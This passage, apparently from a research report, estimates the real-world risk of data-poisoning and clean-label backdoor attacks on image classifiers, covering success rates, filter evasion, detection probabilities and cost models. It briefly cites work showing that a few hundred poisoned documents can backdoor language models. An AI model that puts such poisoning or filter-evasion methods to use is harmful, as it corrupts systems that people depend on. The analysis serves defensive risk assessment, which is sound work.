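None of these cases is a feature-collision, polytope or clean-label backdoor attack on a deployed image classifier. The nearest match from the earlier sections is Geiping and colleagues' test on Google's Cloud AutoML, in which they poisoned their own upload to a commercial service. The early MITRE list has entries about face recognition, including one about a hijacked camera, but doesn't label them as poisoning.

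These lists cover only a small part of the record, so there could be a relevant case among the thousands of entries in the larger databases, in news reports or in a company's private files. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, but their statement doesn't cover 2025 or 2026.

### Nightshade

Some people deliberately post altered images online. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists change their pictures slightly before publishing them. The changes mislead a network about the picture's features, much as feature collision does. If a developer trains an image generator on enough altered pictures of dogs, the generator may start to draw cats when asked for a dog.

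Artists use Nightshade to discourage companies from training on their work without permission, and its inventors designed it to work against image generators. A classifier trained on the same pictures might learn something wrong from them, but the artists aren't trying to get a particular photograph misclassified or to plant a trigger. Nightshade is therefore evidence that ordinary people can and will put altered pictures where scrapers may find them, but it isn't an example of the attacks in this report.

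## From laboratory success rates to an estimate of risk

An attack success rate is a conditional probability, the chance that a model outputs the intended class if the poison images are already in the training data, the victim trains the way the researchers assumed, and the model later receives the right picture. Risk is the unconditional chance that a system suffers harm in some period, multiplied by the size of the harm. Bullseye Polytope's 85% success rate in the standard benchmark applies only when all the benchmark's conditions are met. If one company in 10,000 met them in a given year, the average company's chance of a successful attack that year would be 0.0085%.

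### Seven events between an attacker and harm

An attack does harm only if all of these happen:

1. Someone tries it.
2. The poison images get into the training data with the planned labels.
3. They survive any filtering.
4. The victim trains in a way that leaves the model vulnerable.
5. The attack transfers to the victim's model.
6. The model later receives the target image, or a picture with the trigger.
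7. The resulting error causes harm.

The probability of harm is the product of seven probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(7 given 1 to 6)

Researchers have studied these events very unevenly:

| Event | Existing evidence | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | A few crude poisoning cases and researchers' demonstrations | The number of attempts |
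| The images get in | Counts of search results and expired domains, surveys of data access | How many of a stranger's pictures reach a given dataset |
| They survive filtering | Laboratory tests of filters | How many developers use a filter |
| The victim's training is vulnerable | A survey in which about half of participants fine-tuned other organisations' models | Which layers developers retrain, and from which networks |
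| The attack transfers | Many trials on small pictures | Success against large, current extractors |
| The right picture arrives | A few tests with new views and real objects | How often this happens with a system in use |
| The error causes harm | Almost nothing for poisoned image classifiers | How often people or other checks catch the error |

The last event is easy to overlook because most experiments end with the model's output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook blocks spam, using a system in which fooling the classifier is only one part of a successful attack. A spammer first has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity. A network then classifies the content of the post, and a further step decides whether to remove the post, ban the user or wait.

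### A worked example

The benchmark gives a combined figure for vulnerable training and transfer that can be used to estimate the chance that one attempt leads to harm, but the figure depends on the setting. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeds 85% of the time against a known frozen extractor, about 36 times as often as against a network trained from scratch (2.33%). A developer can pick the right figure because they know how their company trains its models, but an outsider estimating the risk to companies in general can't.

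That leaves four events: the poisoned images get into the training set, they survive filtering, the right picture reaches the classifier, and the error causes harm. Suppose, using invented values, that the estimator can only place each probability between 2% and 20%. The product of the four probabilities is then between 0.00000016 and 0.0016, a 10,000-fold range. With the benchmark's range included, the chance of harm per attempt is between about 1 in 270 million and 1 in 740. Estimating the overall risk also requires the number of attempts, which is still missing.

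Better laboratory measurements would hardly narrow this range. Running 1,300 trials instead of 100 would cut the standard error on the 85% from 3.6 percentage points to 1, but the factor of 10,000 would stay the same.

The full range allows for all four guesses being too high, or too low, at once. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who underestimates how much attackers know about their victims will be too optimistic about several events. If the errors were independent, and every value were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of possible products would span a factor of only about 80.

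### When the attacker adapts

The formula is exact only when its probabilities are conditional. Multiplying figures from separate experiments can give a badly wrong answer, because the attacker can adapt the attack to the victim.

Take the Deep k-NN filter, which drops pictures whose neighbours have other labels. In Aghakhani and colleagues' test with k at 10, Bullseye Polytope never succeeded with five poison images but succeeded 26.5% of the time with ten. Suppose the attacker has a 20% chance of getting five images into the dataset and a 4% chance of getting ten in:

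| Attack | Images get in (invented) | Success despite the filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five images | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten images | 4% | 26.5% | 1.1% |

The relevant quantity is the largest product that any one strategy can reach. An attacker who knows about the filter will use ten images and succeed 1.1% of the time. An estimate based on the five-image attack puts the risk at zero. Multiplying the highest figure from each column gives 5.3%, which is too high because no single attack achieves both figures.

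Attackers can also choose their victims. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies train on scraped pictures and 20 use an extractor that an outsider could guess. Multiplying the shares suggests that 2% of companies do both. If five actually do both, a randomly chosen company has a 5% chance of being exposed, but an attacker who can identify those five and doesn't mind which one to attack will always pick an exposed company.

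This kind of dependence can also favour the defender. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 271 practitioners, companies with more mature AI projects tended to take less of their training data from public sources. The correlation was weak (−0.24), but it suggests that the most rewarding victims may be harder to reach than average.

The choice of target image matters in the same way. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by its success on the hardest images, because an attack that works only on easy ones isn't very powerful. That is a sensible test of an attack method, but it would understate the risk from an attacker who can choose an easy target.

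### What an absence of incidents proves

None of the poisoning cases described earlier was a clean-label attack on a deployed image classifier. This is reassuring only to the extent that people would notice such attacks.

Let r be the share of systems that attackers have poisoned and d the chance that an attack, once carried out, ends up on record. The chance of finding no recorded attack among N systems is (1 − rd)^N. For 1,000 systems, this falls below 5% once rd exceeds about 0.3%, so with 95% confidence r is at most 0.3% divided by d:

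| Share of attacks that end up on record | Upper limit on the share of poisoned systems |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 330 or fewer | No limit |

Attackers might have poisoned 1% of systems or only 0.01%. If every attack were discovered, finding no attacks among 1,000 systems would be about 21,000 times as likely under the lower rate. If one attack in 100 were discovered, it would be only 1.1 times as likely, so finding none would barely favor the lower rate.

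The value of d is probably small. A targeted attack may change the output for only one picture. Even if that picture is in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A model that is 95% accurate already misclassifies one picture in 20, so an operator who sees the error will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. For the attack to become public, the operator would have to investigate the error, trace it to the training data and tell someone outside the company. If 20% of attacks caused an error that someone noticed, a tenth of those led to the right diagnosis and half of the diagnoses became public, d would be 1%.

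Nobody has measured d, the probability that an attack is noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked their participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, about what random picks would produce, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis. They suggest that there are few known incidents partly because few systems give outsiders the necessary access. That may be right, but we can't tell from incident counts whether attacks are rare or rarely noticed, because the count depends only on the product rd.

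Some searches are more informative. For example, when Carlini and colleagues checked CC3M's files against the originals, d was high for the expired-domain attack. Attacks that cause large or repeated losses are also more likely to be investigated, so the lack of incidents is better evidence against a wave of damaging attacks than against a few quiet ones.

A keyword search is much weaker evidence. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Journalists seldom use either term, so the search could have missed relevant stories. The calculation above also assumes that the 1,000 systems are a fair sample and that someone monitored them, but incident databases don't record how many systems had no incident.

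### The case for taking the threat seriously

People who consider these attacks a practical threat argue that attacks keep improving, that strangers can contribute training data, and that a few poisoned images can be enough.

Published results support the first premise. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods they tested posed no practical threat but that some recent ones should concern practitioners, and they expected further advances. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger is one such advance, though it works much better on tiny images than on larger photographs.

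The best evidence for the second premise is the work on expired domains by Carlini and colleagues. They assume an attacker with little skill or money. They point out that criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal user data and take over email accounts, so poisoning a dataset this way would need no new criminal skill. One explanation they offer for the lack of known attacks on web-scale datasets is that earlier research ignored how an attacker would get the data in. But an attacker who owns the domain hosting a picture has little need for a clean-label method, so this work is better evidence for poisoning in general than for clean-label attacks.

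Experiments also support the third premise. Five poisoned images can be enough against a frozen feature extractor, and three were enough for the Narcissus backdoor on a set of celebrity photographs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, but that number doesn't apply to image classifiers, which are a different kind of system.

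The argument's weak point is that its premises come from different experiments. The five-image attacks did best when the attacker knew the extractor, while Carlini and colleagues replaced whole pictures instead of altering them slightly. No experiment has shown a stranger poisoning a company's classifier by posting a few altered pictures online that the company's own process then collects. The premises could therefore all be true even if the whole attack is impractical. The best answer is that attackers need only one weak victim, and security engineers usually try to close an attack route before anyone has carried out the whole attack.

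### The case that attackers have better options

Sceptics argue that researchers grant attackers too much and that real attackers would choose something cheaper.

Researchers often concede the first point. Xu and colleagues give their attacker the clean training data, the architecture and the training method to measure the strongest possible threat. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. The standard reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. This reply is strong for frozen extractors, because attackers can download the same public networks as everyone else. It is weaker for access to the data, because downloading a public network doesn't let an attacker change a company's private photographs.

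For the second point, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages that relies on image classifiers. In July 2022, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these to find 100 possible adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to fool a network. The attackers had used simple tricks that require no knowledge of the network and no gradient calculations, such as restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the picture (20).

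This is useful evidence about what criminals do, but it concerns evasion and isn't direct evidence about poisoning. The sample also contained only pages for which the detector's output was uncertain. A well-made adversarial example could cause the detector to classify a phishing page as safe with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. In the slides for a 2023 talk with the same title as their paper, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

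An attacker considering poisoning also has easier options. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the example of a company that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name until their filters treat the name as a sign of spam. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that someone who could alter a hospital scan to change a cancer diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. An attacker could also take a job as a labeller and enter false labels.

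The best reply is that an easier method is an alternative only if it achieves the same goal. Suppose several labellers check every picture and the attacker can't reach the company's records or alter the picture that the model will later receive. That rules out false labels, edited records and evasion, and a triggerless clean-label attack may be the easiest one left. Nobody has counted how many organisations are in this position. The dispute depends largely on that number, because both sides agree that an attack can work very well for someone with the right access even if hardly anyone has a reason to use it.

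### Putting costs into the estimate

Apruzzese and colleagues propose judging how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost, then combining that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth deploying if the risk justifies its cost.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker and costs $2,000, including labour. The expected gain before costs is $8,500 at Bullseye Polytope's 85% success rate against a known extractor, but $850 at its 8.5% rate against unfamiliar networks, so the attack is profitable only when the extractor is known. Hiding the extractor would therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their success rate, which is another reason not to treat the events in the chain as independent.

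Real costs are hard to find. Of the 88 papers in the review, 27% didn't mention economics at all. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides that only three gave a cost in dollars, and that none included human effort. The usual substitutes for cost, such as the number of queries, can mislead. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two sent only 320 queries to the detectors but finished on day 42, while a single person who sent 608 queries finished on day 12. Days are also an imperfect measure, because the winners spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. For clean-label attacks, the graphics-card time in published papers is probably a small part of what an attack requires, because getting the pictures into the right dataset could take much longer than making them.

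Raff and colleagues use a formula to ask when a company should accept lower accuracy in return for a model that resists attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making the model robust and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others. If all errors cost the same, and training the robust model costs nothing extra, the two options break even when

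z = pA

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points.

If an error caused by an attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives kp(A − z) = (1 − p)z. In Peri and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94% to 85%. If one input in a million were an attack, that loss would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For an average company, this is a strong argument against defences that substantially lower accuracy, but not against filters that barely affect it.

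The formula fits poisoning less well than evasion. A triggerless attack may involve a single input, so p can be close to zero even if the attack is certain to happen. Raff and colleagues set p near zero for all poisoning, describe the cost of an attack as "large" and conclude that the risk is close to zero. That doesn't follow, because a tiny number multiplied by an unspecified large one may not be small. They say that these values are their own judgement and that a particular company may face more danger than the average one.

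They also looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with limited or no knowledge of the model, and found none to include among their eight case studies. But they had excluded attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

As a cheaper protection, Raff and colleagues recommend cryptographically signing each picture and its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. Like a published hash, a signature can't reveal changes that a clean-label attacker made before anyone collected the picture. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that such an attacker needs a more powerful method, and that the company can return to an earlier version of its data. The company can do that only if it knows that an attack happened and roughly when.

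*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of the assessment. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about its design, its exposure to a particular kind of attacker and the damage that errors would cause. FRAME combines the answers with a list of what each attack requires and a database of published success rates, then ranks the attacks by risk score. It covers far more of the chain than a benchmark does, and the owner doesn't need to be an expert on attacks.

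FRAME's scores depend on which published results it uses. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used a different network, so the choice of result could decide where the attack ranks. Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real applications and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analysis. But the experts have read much of the same literature and have no better data on how often attacks happen. Their agreement suggests that FRAME reproduces expert judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement is correct. FRAME's ranking may help a company decide what to fix first, but the company shouldn't read the scores as probabilities.

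A developer can get some information about how easy the company's own pictures are to attack without running any attacks. Xu and colleagues start with a clean model, compute the gradient that would train it to put a given picture in the wrong class, and find the smallest single step along that gradient that changes the predicted class. For example, in a two-class linear model where pictures have feature vectors of length 1, a picture whose correct class leads by 4 needs a step of about 4.1. If the lead is 0.5, a step of 0.8 is enough, so that picture is probably much easier to attack.

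Xu and colleagues also use the altered weights to compute a lower limit on the share of poisoned data needed to produce those weights. An attack might succeed with less, because other weights that misclassify the same picture might take less poisoned data to produce. Both measures are more useful for ranking pictures than for predicting success rates. A company could use them to decide which faces or road signs to protect first, for example by having a person check the model's output on those pictures.
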